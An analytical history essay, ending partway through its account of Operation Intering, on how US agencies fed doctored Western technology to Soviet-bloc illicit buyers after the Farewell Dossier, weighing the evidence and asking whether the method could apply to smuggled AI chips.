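# Feeding defective technology to a rival's illicit buyers, from the Farewell Dossier to smuggled AI chips

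## How states buy forbidden technology, and the openings this gives

Export controls are laws that forbid the sale of listed technology to listed countries or buyers, or require the seller to get a licence first. A state shut out by these laws can go without, build its own version, or buy in secret through agents, front companies, brokers and smugglers. A chain of such intermediaries is an illicit acquisition channel, and its weakness is that the buying state cannot easily check who is selling to it. In the early 1980s the CIA and the FBI exploited this weakness, using documents that a KGB officer, Vladimir Vetrov, had given to French intelligence. They supplied the Soviet bloc with doctored goods, which are products altered to look genuine on arrival and to fail or mislead later. The United States now restricts sales of advanced AI chips to China, but smugglers still bring some in, which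 raises the question of whether the same method could work again.

### Export controls in outline

Western countries controlled trade with the Soviet Union to protect their military advantage in technology. The National Academies' *Finding Common Ground* (1991) explains that NATO did not expect to match the Warsaw Pact in troops or conventional weapons, and relied on better technology to make up the difference. The alliance therefore had to control "dual-use" goods, which have both civilian and military applications, as well as arms.

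The allies coordinated their rules through CoCom, the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, which began work in January 1950 with seven members and had seventeen when it closed in March 1994. *Multilateral Export Control Policy*, a 1979 chapter by the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, describes how it worked. CoCom kept separate lists for munitions, atomic energy and industrial goods. Most of the arguments were about the industrial list, which covered things like computers and jet engines. A firm that wanted to sell an embargoed item had to ask for an exception, and every member government had to agree.

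But CoCom was not based on a treaty and had no enforcement powers. Sweden, Switzerland and Austria stayed outside it. According to the National Academies, most members rarely restricted sales of controlled goods to countries that were not themselves targets, so a seller could often openly ship a machine barred from Moscow to a country from which a dealer might send it on.

Computers were a particularly hard case because the Soviet Union badly wanted them and the most powerful ones could help design nuclear weapons and break codes. *National Security Decision Memorandum 247* (1974) set the American rule. It raised the ceiling for relatively routine sales from a processing rate of 8 million bits per second to 32 million, required case-by-case review of faster machines for "demonstrably peaceful applications", and kept restrictions on the technology for designing and making computers. Gus Weiss,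 the White House official who ran the study behind it, later wrote that it banned exports of the largest machines. The memorandum is less absolute, but its practical effect may have been close to a ban. In *Duping the Soviets*, Weiss wrote that Soviet engineers would now have to design powerful computers themselves and rely on spies for what they could not do.

Today's disputed technology is the GPU, or graphics processing unit. Engineers first built GPUs to draw images, which takes many simple calculations at once, and AI models need much the same arithmetic. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, wrote in *Preventing AI Chip Smuggling to China* (2023) that a single developer at the frontier needs thousands or even tens of thousands of AI chips. In October 2022 the US Commerce Department restricted sales to China of chips above set performance thresholds. The stated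 aim, quoted in Gerut's *Encrypted texts reveal how Nvidia chips and U.S. tech are being smuggled* (2026), was to hold back Chinese military modernisation, intelligence work and surveillance. The restriction is not a complete ban. In March 2026 the head of Nvidia, the leading maker of these chips, said the company was starting production of its H200 model for customers in China.

### The Soviet buying system

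The U.S. Department of Defense's *Soviet Acquisition of Militarily Significant Western Technology* (1985) is the fullest public description of how Moscow got round the controls. The Pentagon was arguing for tighter controls when it published the report, so its claims about how much the Soviet military gained deserve some skepticism. Its account of how the Soviets organised the acquisition seems more reliable, since much of it appears to come from the Soviets' own reports.

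The Military-Industrial Commission, known by its Russian initials as the VPK, was at the centre of the Soviet effort. It brought together the heads of the main weapons-making ministries. Design bureaus in twelve industries told the commission which Western machines, samples or documents they wanted. The commission listed these requests as "requirements", gave them priorities and budgets, and assigned them to collectors. A press report of the time, *Pentagon Sheds Light on How West's Technology Ends Up in Soviet Weapons*, likened the commission to a Sears catalogue store for the Soviet high command.

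The requirements were specific. One allocated more than 1.25 million rubles for an American MK 46 torpedo, and another more than 50,000 for a radio from the U-2 spy plane. Some named the Western firm that had the item, and occasionally the person. The commission set aside about half a billion rubles a year for such purchases, or roughly $1.4 billion in 1980 purchasing power.

Several services competed to fill the orders. The KGB used Directorate T, its science and technology department, which had about 1,000 officers. Nearly 300 of them served abroad in the directorate's field arm, Line X. Most were trained scientists and engineers posing as science attachés or trade officials. The GRU, the military intelligence service, had some 1,500 officers overseas, and their duties all included collecting technology. The Pentagon thought the GRU was more successful than the KGB at serving several weapons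 ministries, partly because its officers better understood what the designers wanted.

East European intelligence services also did much of the collecting. Western firms tended to see Poles and Hungarians as less of a threat than Russians, and some countries, including the United States, let East European officials travel more freely than Soviet ones. Moscow paid its allies partly in weapons, according to a report that the Congressional Research Service (1982) reproduced.

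These efforts targeted one-of-a-kind items, which Soviet engineers mostly wanted to copy or learn from. A separate programme, run largely through the Ministry of Foreign Trade, bought equipment in bulk for production lines. In one year in the early 1970s, it illegally imported 30 machines for growing silicon crystals and 99 diffusion furnaces, which are used in making chips. For these purchases, Moscow relied on what the Pentagon called diverters-for-hire, Western traders who handled the false paperwork, dummy firms and shipping for a fee or commission. The Pentagon counted more than 300 firms in over 30 countries engaged in diversion. One West German trader, Richard Mueller, at one time had more than 75 firms in six countries, and met his Soviet customers in Moscow to keep the business secret.

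The sources disagree about how well the system did. The U.S. Department of Defense says it met about a third of requirements each year, wholly or in part, while Weiss credits Line X with meeting two-thirds to three-quarters. The figures may measure different things, since the Pentagon's is annual and covers every collector, while Weiss seems to be describing Line X's record since 1970. By either estimate, buyers in Moscow always had a long list of things they still wanted and had the money to buy. The practice continued after the Soviet Union ended. A source quoted in Fortune (2026) says that all of Russia's security and intelligence services now help to obtain barred technology.

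### Why the illicit buyer is exposed

When the Soviet Union bought Western equipment legally, it could post "acceptance engineers" to the factory, often for a year or more, to inspect the goods as workers made them. (Some used the posting to steal designs.) A buyer using smugglers gives up that kind of access and nearly all of an ordinary customer's other protections, including a warranty and the ability to sue a dealer who sends faulty goods.

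A state that buys technology illegally also cannot safely ask the maker for help. In 1982 the Soviet Union sent a $70,000 computer back to Comtal, the American company that sold it, for an upgrade. The computer, which sharpened photographs taken from aircraft and satellites, had left the United States illegally by way of Britain, and federal agents in California seized it, as The Christian Science Monitor's *Soviet computer device siezed on return to US* reported. Buyers of smuggled AI chips face a similar difficulty, since Nvidia told Gerut that it gives no service or support for diverted systems.

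The U.S. Department of Defense noted that Soviet officials kept little or no contact with their diverters, and left them to choose the front companies, suppliers, warehouses and route. This protected Soviet officers from arrest, but it also meant that they knew very little about where a crate had been. They vetted diverters sometimes rigorously and sometimes superficially, and most valued traders who delivered on schedule at close to the agreed price. They usually paid by letter of credit, under which a bank ordinarily pays out if the shipping documents are correct, whether or not the machine works.

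Soviet buyers had some protection against defective goods. Some diverters set up, tested and serviced the equipment they delivered. A dealer like Mueller, who sold to Moscow for years, would have risked a good business by cheating. The Soviet Union also had engineers whose job was to take Western products apart. Buyers were most exposed when the purchase was a one-off, the dealer was new, and nobody on the Soviet side had handled a genuine example before.

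### What a state can do with a channel it has found

The obvious response to an illicit supply channel is to close it. In October 1981 the US Customs Service began Operation Exodus, which tightened inspections at 22 ports. The Christian Science Monitor's *US agencies vie in curbing exports* (1982) describes how agents in Cleveland seized a Hewlett-Packard logic analyser, labelled as a harmless minicomputer, on its way to East Germany through Austria. Closing a channel keeps the goods at home and can put people in prison. But the buyer also learns that the route has gone, and because hundreds of trading firms were in the business, there was usually another.

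A state may leave an illicit buying channel running so that it can learn who works in it, what the buyer wants and which employees of Western firms are helping. *Farewell Dossier* (Oleson, 2024), a history of the Vetrov case for a journal of former intelligence officers, says that the first proposals in Washington were to expel the Soviet officers involved, but only after identifying their sources. The drawback of waiting is that real technology keeps reaching the other side.

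Substitution means replacing an intercepted shipment with something worthless. On 3 June 1981, an electronics dealer named Dietmar Ulrichshofer opened a crate in a Vienna warehouse, expecting American equipment for making semiconductors, and found sand. Customs agents had seized the machinery in Los Angeles and filled the crate themselves. According to The Christian Science Monitor, prosecutors alleged that his network had been supplying the Soviet Union for three years. Weiss describes a similar case involving an embargoed computer that Line X had ordered through a company created for that one deal. Officials refilled the container with sandbags and a note. The buyer loses money and months of waiting, but substitution does no further damage because the buyer discovers it on opening the crate.

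An agency that doctors goods tries to delay the buyer's discovery of the defect for as long as possible. In January 1982 Weiss suggested to William Casey, the director of the CIA, that the United States supply what Line X was looking for in versions that "would appear genuine but would later fail". The buyer would pay for the product, install it and come to depend on it. This requires the channel to stay open, so an agency planning to doctor goods has reason to object when another wants to make arrests.

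### What doctoring has to get right

The saboteur must first know what the buyer wants. The Soviet requirements lists were ideal because they gave the item, the budget and sometimes the expected supplier. Some of this knowledge can also be had without a spy. After 1985 a CIA paper, *Soviet Requirements for Western Technology*, set out a method for forecasting what Moscow would ask for next. A saboteur might use such a forecast to decide which kinds of machine to prepare, but could hardly learn from it which officer was about to buy one, or through whom.

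The saboteur then has to get into the supply channel, either by controlling a seller or broker or by intercepting the shipment. The Americans had an advantage because about 60 percent of the acquisitions the Soviets valued most were of US origin, although Soviet collectors often obtained them in other countries. But a buyer with several suppliers may receive a good copy from one and a doctored copy from another, and can then compare the two.

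The product also has to pass inspection. Oleson quotes the columnist William Safire on computer chips "designed to pass Soviet quality tests and then to fail in operation". The difficulty of passing inspection depends on how the buyer plans to use the goods. Engineers who want to copy a sample will take it apart and study it closely, so they are more likely to notice a flaw, but if they miss it, they could reproduce it in every copy. Buyers may inspect a furnace meant for a production line more briefly and put it straight into use.

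Even a flaw that gets past the inspectors may do no useful damage. The U.S. Department of Defense estimated that the Soviets used only about half of the 6,000 to 10,000 pieces of hardware they acquired each year to bring Western technology into military research. Some of the rest may have gone to factories, but a saboteur who altered goods at random would still have wasted much of the effort. A doctored item has to end up where its failure does serious damage, and the saboteur seldom controls where it goes after delivery.

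Last, nobody should be able to trace the failure to whoever caused it. Spies call this deniability. The victim blames the breakdown on chance, poor quality or some other culprit. Failures in Soviet industry had plenty of plausible innocent explanations, since by Weiss's own description its quality control was poor and its plants were badly organised. But Weiss did not think secrecy was essential. He argued that if the KGB learned of the scheme, it would start to doubt and reject everything Line X collected, and the operation "would succeed even if compromised".

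That argument holds only if the buyer cannot reliably tell sound goods from doctored ones. Even then, the last two conditions still conflict, because a breakdown serious enough to set back a weapons programme is the kind most likely to be investigated, and one that passes for ordinary bad luck may not do the buyer much harm.

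## The Farewell documents and the CIA programme of 1982

The CIA's knowledge of what Moscow wanted to buy came from Vladimir Vetrov, a Soviet engineer and KGB officer. From 1965 to 1970 he worked in Paris, where his job was to buy or steal technology with military uses. One night in 1970 he drove into a lamp post while drunk. Afraid of what his superiors would do, he called his friend Jacques Prévost, a senior employee of the French electronics firm Thomson-CSF, who helped him hide the accident from Soviet officials. According to Oleson, Prévost also worked for the DST, the French counter-espionage police.

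The DST tried to recruit Vetrov and failed, according to *Affaire Farewell* (2021), an article from AASSDN, an association of former members of the French secret services. The KGB later sent him to Canada, recalled him early, apparently over some misconduct, and gave him a desk job at Directorate T in Moscow, where he evaluated what Line X collected. Secret files spent a few days in his office before going back to the safe, so he saw far more than the KGB's usual division of secrets would have allowed. Because he knew so much, he had almost no chance of another foreign posting. He wrote a report on how the directorate could work better, but his superiors ignored it.

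People who have studied the case disagree about why Vetrov turned. Weiss says his reasons were ideological. The Russian journalist Sergei Kostin, whose 1997 book drew on a summary of the KGB's investigation, wrote that this idea made everyone who had known Vetrov laugh. Oleson thinks Vetrov was frustrated with the Soviet system and perhaps had a personal grudge, and notes that he never asked for money or a new life in the West.

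In 1980 Vetrov contacted Prévost again and offered to spy for the DST. This was an odd choice, because the DST worked inside France and a separate service, the SDECE, ran French spies abroad. CF2R's *La véritable portée de l’affaire Farewell* (2009), by Eric Denécé, director of this French intelligence research centre, gives several reasons why the DST kept the case: the two services were rivals, the KGB closely watched the SDECE's Moscow station, and some people suspected the KGB had infiltrated the SDECE itself.

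The DST had no network in Moscow, so it relied first on Thomson-CSF's representative there, and then on a military attaché and his wife. Vetrov and the attaché's wife swapped shopping baskets in a market. Vetrov handed over the first documents in March 1981, according to AASSDN's *Farewell* (2021). The Americans supplied the camera technology, and at first only they could develop the film.

### What Vetrov handed over

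Weiss gives the total as 4,000 KGB documents. Denécé gives nearly 3,000, as does AASSDN's *Quelles conséquences géopolitiques de l’affaire Farewell ?* (2021), an account of a 2012 conference in Paris. One of the speakers there was Raymond Nart, who had run the case for the DST. Oleson writes of some 4,000 pages, so the figures may refer to different things.

According to Weiss, the documents named more than 200 Line X officers at ten KGB stations and contained more than 100 leads to people they had recruited. AASSDN gives 222 officers under diplomatic cover and another 70 clandestine agents of Directorate T. Vetrov did not know who the Western recruits were and could only help to describe them, which is presumably why Weiss calls them leads. The collection also included Directorate T's own summary reports, which were probably the source of Weiss's estimate of how many requirements Line X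 had met. About 70 percent of Vetrov's information concerned the United States.

Denécé doubts that all this was as new as admirers of the case suggest, since Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet officer who spied for the West, had revealed the aims of Soviet scientific espionage in 1961. But Weiss describes how he and a few colleagues tried to interest American intelligence in the problem during the 1970s, and got answers such as "no evidence" and "no sources". Both accounts may be right. Western governments knew that the Soviets stole technology but, according to AASSDN, were surprised to learn from the documents how systematically the Military-Industrial Commission planned the theft.

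The DST long worried that Vetrov was a KGB plant meant to mislead it. Mitterrand later suspected that the CIA had invented Vetrov to test French loyalty. Neither theory is convincing. It is hard to think of a deception valuable enough for Moscow to sacrifice its technology spies across the West, and the CIA could hardly have wanted to give France a detailed account of how badly American secrets were leaking.

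François Mitterrand became president of France in May 1981 and took Communist ministers into his government, which worried Washington. At the Ottawa summit that July, he privately told Ronald Reagan about Vetrov and offered to share the material. Reagan's diary entry about meeting Mitterrand, quoted on the security podcast Malicious Life, covers only his economic programme and high interest rates. The podcast says the subject of Vetrov was too secret to write down. The documents reached the CIA in August, according to The Moscow Times' *CIA Sabotage 'Helped Crush Soviet Economy'*, a 2004 article about the memoir of Thomas Reed, who had served with Weiss on the National Security Council staff.

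### Why the shopping list mattered more than the names

The names were mainly useful for arresting or expelling people. A government can do that to an officer only once, and afterwards the KGB knows he was identified and can replace him. His name also does not help a saboteur decide what to offer him.

The list of unmet requirements solved that problem. If Line X had filled two-thirds to three-quarters of its orders, a quarter to a third were still open, and Vetrov's reports covered these too. Weiss called them the "shopping list". The CIA could use it to prepare a product for a customer who was already looking for one and had the budget for it. The KGB was also less likely to have a genuine example of something it had so far failed to get.

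The list also showed where the Soviets were weak, since the ministries asked for what they could not make well themselves. Oleson writes that the CIA learned from the documents that the Soviets were much further behind in computers than the agency had believed. American planners could therefore guess which failures would harm the Soviets.

Vetrov stopped appearing at meetings after February 1982, only weeks after Weiss had put his plan to William Casey at the CIA. The programme went ahead without him, but the Americans would get no new shopping lists from him as the old one went out of date. Vetrov's job was to evaluate what Line X brought in, so he might also have been able to report whether the doctored goods had arrived and what Soviet engineers thought of them.

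### Weiss's proposal

Weiss read the documents in October and November 1981. By then, the CIA's operations directorate had been struggling to find a response. When Weiss suggested supplying doctored goods in January 1982, Casey liked the idea and took it to Reagan, who approved it.

According to Oleson, who draws on a 2020 Wired article by the journalist Alex French, Casey briefed the secretaries of state, defense and commerce and the director of the FBI. He kept the plan from Congress, the rest of the State Department and White House officials who favoured détente, because any of them might have blocked or leaked it. The CIA task force also worked around skeptical senior colleagues. This secrecy is one reason so much of the story now depends on a few people's memories.

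According to Weiss, the CIA's project leader and his staff studied the Farewell documents alongside export licence applications and other intelligence, then worked out how to get altered products to the KGB. The FBI handled the work inside the United States, including sales to Soviet bloc buyers, and the CIA handled it overseas. The Pentagon contributed misleading information about stealth aircraft, space defence and tactical aircraft.

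American companies helped to prepare the goods. According to a book by the historian Derek Leebaert, cited by Oleson, the president of Texas Instruments let the CIA place one of the company's chip-testing machines within reach of Soviet collectors in Rotterdam. The machine was to work normally for the first few months so that its new owners would trust it. This story is more specific than most of the others because it includes the names of the company and the port, but the book was published two decades after the events.

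Weiss's article gives the programme no code name. Malicious Life calls it Operation Kudo.

### How good is the evidence for the results?

Weiss gives only a brief list of results. According to him, the Soviet military ended up with doctored chips in its equipment, a gas pipeline got faulty turbines, and several chemical plants and a tractor factory lost production because they had used defective plans. He also says the Pentagon supplied misleading aerospace data. He cites no government record for any of this. His notes refer instead to Peter Schweizer's *Victory*, a 1995 book on Reagan's strategy against the Soviet Union, and to a conversation with James Fletcher, the administrator of NASA.

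The claim about aerospace data has the best support. In 1986 the trade magazine Aviation Week reported that the Defense Department had been deliberately misrepresenting published technical data for more than two years. Time's *Sorry, Wrong Numbers* summarised the report a week later and listed the subjects as high-speed microchips, stealth aircraft and perhaps the Strategic Defense Initiative, Reagan's planned shield against nuclear missiles. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Congress, Soviets Fooled on ‘Star Wars,’ Paper Says*, four former Reagan officials told the New York Times in 1993 that the missile-shield project had fed the Soviets "half-truths and lies" and rigged a test in 1984. The Pentagon denied rigging the test.

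There is reporting from the time that the Pentagon was putting out false data, and later testimony from several officials. But this may not be the programme that Weiss describes. Falsifying published figures is different from slipping altered products to Line X, and "more than two years" before the Aviation Week report would mean a start in about 1983 or early 1984. Weiss says Aviation Week reported that the CIA, the Pentagon and the FBI supplied modified products, but Time's list consists entirely of misleading data.

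Weiss does not specify the type of chips, the date or the weapon involved. Richard Allen, Reagan's first national security adviser, gives his account some support. In the Miller Center's *Richard Allen Oral History*, a 2002 interview, Allen recalled feeding the Soviets "bad computer technology, bad oil drilling technology" that never worked. But Allen left office in January 1982, just as the programme was getting under way, and he gives much of the credit to the staff of his successor, William Clark. He therefore probably heard about most of it from other people.

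The turbine claim has a different problem, which is that accounts of it differ. Weiss wrote about flawed turbines on a gas pipeline, Allen about oil drilling technology, and Reed about pipeline software that caused an explosion. All three could be true. Weiss estimated that energy exports earned about two-thirds of the Soviet Union's hard currency, and Soviet engineers badly wanted American equipment, so it would have made sense to sabotage several kinds of goods. But the three men may also be remembering the same operation differently, or repeating stories that changed in retelling.

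The claims about the chemical plants and the tractor factory have the least evidence. Weiss does not name a plant or say how much production it lost, and Soviet factories were prone to disruption anyway. Oleson's list of results, compiled from later accounts, includes corrupted software that disrupted factories, but Weiss mentions no such software.

Weiss also writes that the Soviet space shuttle "was a rejected NASA design", apparently relying on his conversation with Fletcher. Oleson repeats the claim and adds that the shuttle never flew. This is one of the few claims that can be checked against a known outcome, and it fits that outcome poorly. The Soviet shuttle, Buran, flew without a crew in November 1988 and landed safely, and it closely resembled the shuttle that NASA had built. If the Americans did pass on a rejected design, Soviet engineers do not seem to have depended on it.

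These accounts are also less independent than they look. Weiss cites Schweizer's book, which relies heavily on interviews with former officials, and Allen recommends the book in his interview. Reed worked with Weiss on the National Security Council staff. William Safire, who popularised the story in 2004, wrote in a column carried by the Taipei Times (2004) that Weiss had "worked down the hall from me" in the Nixon White House. Kostin and Éric Raynaud's *Farewell*, an expanded version of Kostin's earlier book, is more useful on Vetrov's life and arrest than on what happened to any doctored goods.

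The CIA probably did run such a programme. It published Weiss's article in its own journal, and Reed said the CIA had cleared his account for publication. This is weaker evidence that the programme achieved much, since an intelligence agency has little reason to suppress stories of its own success.

### Was the programme "never detected"?

Weiss wrote that the programme "had great success, and it was never detected". Reed disagreed, writing that the Soviets eventually realised they had been stealing bogus technology and could not tell which of their equipment was sound.

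Oleson gives evidence for both views, though none of it is strong. Following Leebaert, he writes that managers took the blame when Soviet factories broke down, and that the KGB answered complaints by insisting that the goods were the best the West had. He also reports, citing a YouTube documentary, that Aldrich Ames, a Soviet spy in the CIA, warned the Soviets that the Americans might be feeding them false data about the space shuttle, and that Robert Hanssen, a Soviet spy in the FBI, identified Weiss as the person responsible. Ames began spying in 1985, so any warning from him came about three years after the first shipments.

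Vetrov's fate matters here because the KGB had reason to distrust its recent purchases once it knew what he had given away. In February 1982 he stabbed a man to death in Moscow and wounded his mistress, a KGB secretary. Weiss and Oleson say the dead man was a KGB officer, but AASSDN says he was a policeman. A court sentenced Vetrov to twelve years in prison for the attack, apparently without knowing he was a spy. The DST learned of his arrest only in the autumn, from the Americans. Weiss and Casey worried that his disappearance might have compromised the operation, but the shipments went ahead.

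The sources disagree about when the KGB discovered his spying and when it executed him. Weiss, Denécé and The Moscow Times all date the execution to 1983, and Oleson specifies January. But AASSDN writes that the KGB found him out only after France expelled 47 Soviet officials in April 1983, which would rule out Oleson's date. Kostin and Raynaud date the execution to January 1985, which fits AASSDN's chronology and is probably right. If so, the KGB did not learn that the Americans had its requirements lists until at least a year after the programme began.

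Weiss's claim is therefore plausible for 1982 and early 1983. It is much harder to believe for later years, since by his own account Aviation Week had described the programme in print. He may have meant only that the Soviets never identified particular items as doctored, but even that would be hard for him to know, because Vetrov was in prison and Weiss mentions no other source inside Directorate T.

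### The expulsions and the damage to Line X

Casey also sent his deputy to Europe to warn NATO governments about Line X. France expelled its 47 Soviet officials in April 1983. Oleson writes that other countries expelled another 150 Line X officers over the following year. The total, just under 200, is close to the number of officers and sources that Weiss says the West expelled or compromised.

Oleson adds that the KGB withdrew another 200 officers before anyone could arrest or expel them. That would bring the total to nearly 400, although the Pentagon thought Line X had fewer than 300 officers abroad. Either some of those who left belonged to other departments or the figures overlap.

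Weiss attributes Line X's collapse in Europe to the expulsions rather than the sabotage. That seems right, because doctored goods might have embarrassed Line X and wasted its budget, but they did not remove its officers or expose the people it had recruited. AASSDN also reports that Vladimir Kryuchkov, a later head of the KGB, conceded that Vetrov's treason had put the service in difficulty, which supports Weiss's explanation. It does not mention Kryuchkov complaining of doctored goods, although he would have had little wish to admit that his officers had bought any.

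But Weiss goes too far when he says that the heart of Soviet technology collection "crumbled and would not recover". He concedes that some officers of the GRU, the other main Soviet collector, escaped exposure. Oleson writes that about half of Line X's material came from East European services, especially those of East Germany and Czechoslovakia. If Soviet collectors met a smaller share of their requirements after 1983, that would be good evidence of lasting damage, but neither Weiss nor Oleson gives that figure.

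The expulsions also limited the sabotage, because expelled officers could no longer buy doctored goods. According to Oleson, Weiss told the director of the FBI when it was safe to start acting against Line X's sources. If the shipments began in the first half of 1982 and the French expulsions came in April 1983, the CIA had only about a year to pass goods through Line X before the West began to dismantle it. After that, an American agency with goods to sell was more likely to find East European buyers.

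## How the FBI and CIA got altered goods to Soviet bloc buyers

The best-described channel for doctored goods is Operation Intering, which FBI agents in San Francisco ran in the early 1980s. The journalist Zach Dorfman revealed it in Politico on 4 August 2024, and the Spycraft 101 podcast episode *How the FBI Sabotaged Soviet Tech Spies with Zach Dorfman* (2024) introduced the story as previously unreported. Dorfman's main source was Rick Smith, a retired FBI agent who had spent decades following Soviet and Russian spies around the Bay Area. Smith and his colleagues give far more detail than Weiss's short list of results. But they were describing their own success some forty years later, so their account deserves more trust on how the channel worked than on how much harm it did.

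In Lux Capital's *Silicon Valley's secret industrial spy war*, a podcast interview, Dorfman said he understood the name Intering to be short for "international ring". It is unclear whether Intering was part of the programme that Weiss proposed to Casey or began separately. The FBI's domestic role in that programme would be consistent with Intering being part of it.

### Finding a seller

The operation centred on an Austrian-born entrepreneur in Silicon Valley who sold American electronics to European customers. Dorfman does not name him. The FBI noticed him when he walked into the Soviet consulate in San Francisco. According to Pastor, in *The Secret of the Sabotaged Chips*, he had tried and failed to do legitimate business with the Soviets, and his first conversation with the FBI led nowhere. About a year later, Smith met him again by chance in a bar. The Austrian eventually agreed to pose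 as a crook who would sell the Eastern bloc whatever American law barred it from buying.

He suited the part because most of his cover was true. He had a real business and European customers, and he had approached the Soviets before the FBI approached him. Crooked exporters were also common enough in California that another one was believable. Project Brazen, which produces a podcast that Dorfman hosts, reports that James Harper, a Silicon Valley entrepreneur, began working in the mid-1970s for a ring of technicians secretly supplying the Soviet bloc. A few years later, Harper was selling nuclear weapons secrets to Moscow's allies.

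After brief training, the FBI sent the Austrian to Vienna, where he got an appointment at the Soviet embassy and offered microelectronics and computer technology. The Soviet officers showed some interest, "but they wanted classified information, basically", Smith recalled, as quoted by the Indian broadcaster NDTV. They passed him on to their allies, and he ended up selling mainly to Bulgarians, with East German and Soviet buyers behind them.

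Pastor explains the referral as normal Soviet practice, since a deal through Sofia or East Berlin was harder to trace to Moscow. Bulgaria was also a plausible customer. A US Customs official later called it the centre of computer technology in the Soviet bloc, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1988).

The referral gave the FBI a channel through Bulgaria that did not depend on Line X, so it could continue after France and other countries began expelling Line X officers in 1983. Pastor gives that year as Intering's peak. But the FBI now knew even less about where goods went after delivery. Smith's team could see what the Bulgarians ordered and had to guess whether a machine had stayed in Bulgaria or gone on to a Soviet design bureau.

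### What was in the crates

Slashdot's *How America's FBI Sabotaged Tech-Stealing Spies from the USSR* quotes Dorfman's description of what happened to the goods. The FBI altered some subtly, made others unusable, and sent others in perfect working order to keep the buyers' trust. Some goods never arrived.

A dealer had to sell some goods that worked to keep his customers, and some defective ones to do more than smuggle with government backing. Useless items were the riskiest to send, because the buyer would notice them at once, and they did little harm beyond the money and time he lost. They were tolerable only because other deliveries worked and smuggled electronics sometimes arrived broken.

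The FBI also varied the way things failed. Ed Appel, a former senior FBI official, told Dorfman that some equipment appeared to have suffered "accidental" wear and tear on its long journey east. Other electronics seemed to suffer a chance voltage overload when plugged in. The subtlest changes made parts or chips degrade over time, or left precision tools very slightly inaccurate.

A buyer with a dented machine would blame the courier, and one with a burnt-out circuit would blame the local electricity supply. Precision tools gave the best cover for sabotage. Danny Crichton, who interviewed Dorfman for Lux Capital, suggested that engineers who had never used such a tool would not know whether the fault lay in the machine, its calibration, their own training or the power in the building. Dorfman agreed that a failure should have several possible causes so that the operation can continue.

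This works well for a single failure but less well for a series. If one dealer's machines break more often than everyone else's, the buyer has reason to suspect that dealer, even if each breakdown has an innocent explanation. The only real protection is to keep the failure rate close to what the buyer expects from smuggled goods, which also limits the damage the altered goods can do.

Some of the goods were manufacturing equipment. Pastor mentions "servo recorders", which factories need to make hard drives. A defect in such a machine can spread to everything the factory makes with it, so one altered machine might do more harm than a crate of altered chips. Dorfman says the Soviet attempt to build chip factories was a huge failure, at least partly because of this campaign.

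That is possible, but Intering probably contributed little to the failure. Weiss estimated that the Soviet Union was already more than a decade behind in computers and microelectronics in the early 1970s, long before the sabotage began. The Soviet Union was also buying production equipment in bulk from many other dealers, so Intering's few million dollars' worth of goods, some of them sound, would have been a small part of its supply.

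### The companies that helped

An FBI agent could damage goods by dropping a crate, but altering a precision machine without specialists noticing took people who knew the machine. The most specific example is Texas Instruments' reported help with the chip-testing machine in Rotterdam. According to Pastor, Intering involved both companies and agencies in several countries.

Besides technical skill, a manufacturer could supply genuine stock with the right labels and manuals, and accept an order that its sales department might otherwise have reported. It could also warn the FBI if someone from the buyer's side called to ask about a fault.

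In the same interview, Dorfman and Crichton discussed how a flaw that is too small may do nothing, while a clumsy one may lead a clever engineer to the correct design. Someone therefore had to predict how a Soviet specialist would reason about a subtly flawed machine. Dorfman thought very few people could think like both a spy and an engineer, and had seen no public work on the problem.

A company had good reasons to refuse to sell altered goods. If the story came out, its honest customers might wonder about their own machines, and it would lose any legal business in Eastern Europe. Dorfman and Cadell (2026) report in *China's spies have long been rampant in Silicon Valley* that former FBI officials remember companies and government officials playing down spy cases for fear of harming business. In one case from the late 1980s, FBI agents asked a chief executive to help investigate a suspected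 Chinese operative on the staff, which is a much easier request to grant than one to sell broken products.

### What the FBI gained besides sabotage

Intering also brought in money. Dorfman puts the sales at millions of dollars over several years and lists draining the bloc's funds among the aims. The loss cannot have mattered much to Moscow. Even $10 million in a single year would have been less than 1 percent of the about $1.4 billion that the Soviet Military-Industrial Commission set aside annually for such purchases. Bulgaria's much smaller intelligence service may have felt the loss more.

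The names of the people involved were probably more valuable. Anyone who negotiated with the Austrian, inspected his goods or arranged his payment revealed himself to the FBI. Dorfman says the operation was also meant to expose Americans who were secretly helping the Soviet bloc, and Pastor reports that it led to further investigations. Neither gives a number of arrests.

The orders were also useful as intelligence. Vetrov's shopping list went out of date, but the Austrian's customers kept telling the FBI what they currently wanted, and they backed each request with money. Their orders covered less than the KGB's own files had, since they included only what one group of buyers thought this dealer could get, but the FBI could check them against the older list.

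None of these benefits required the altered machines to cause damage. Even if the buyers had thrown away every altered part, the FBI would still have learned who they were and what they wanted. Intering is therefore easier to defend as an intelligence operation than as sabotage.

### The price of keeping the buyers' trust

In exchange, the FBI had to give the Soviet bloc some of the technology that export controls were meant to keep from it. Dorfman raised this with the retired agents, saying that if too much working equipment got through, the operation might on balance have helped the other side.

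Crichton considered a case in which one device in four works. A buyer who throws away the three bad ones has paid four times the normal price for the good one. If he could not have got the device anywhere else, he is still better off than before, even though the higher price looks like a success for the FBI. More generally, if a share *s* of the devices works and each costs *p*, a working device costs the buyer *p*/*s* on average. The FBI could raise that price by lowering *s*, until the buyer gave up on the seller.

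The calculation assumes that the buyer needs many working devices, as a factory would. A design bureau that wants to copy a device may need only one, because a single working sample reveals nearly all of the design. The number of defective ones sent with it hardly matters. According to Dorfman, the FBI agents eventually concluded that their customers were buying the goods to take them apart and copy them. If they were right, the genuine shipments did more harm to the United States than the one-in-four example suggests. The FBI could limit the damage by sending working examples only of things the bloc already had, but the buyers would then have had less reason to value the seller.

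Altered material can still help the other side if the changes are too slight. Dorfman cited a 1960s case from a book by the journalist David Wise, in which the FBI used an American soldier with access to chemical weapons research to feed altered information to the GRU. According to Dorfman, the information was so close to the truth that it helped Soviet scientists develop the nerve agent Novichok. The link is hard to prove, since the Soviet Union had its own nerve agent programme and might have developed Novichok anyway.

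The agents also worried about who might get hurt. They admitted to Dorfman that they could not be certain where the goods went, and a chip meant for a missile might end up in a hospital. They took some comfort from their conclusion that the buyers only wanted to copy the goods. That reasoning is sound for a sample in a laboratory, but not for production equipment, whose output could go anywhere. Many of the computers in this trade also had civilian uses. The Los Angeles Times reported in 1988 that, according to Customs, a $1.1 million mainframe bound for Bulgaria could help guide missiles or run a mass-transit system.

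### How Intering ended

For some time the buyers were delighted. Dorfman writes that a Warsaw Pact capital held "a literal parade" for the spies who had obtained the forbidden technology, although it is not clear how the FBI learned of it. If the story is true, it may help explain why the channel lasted, because officers who had been honoured for a purchase would have been reluctant to report that it did not work.

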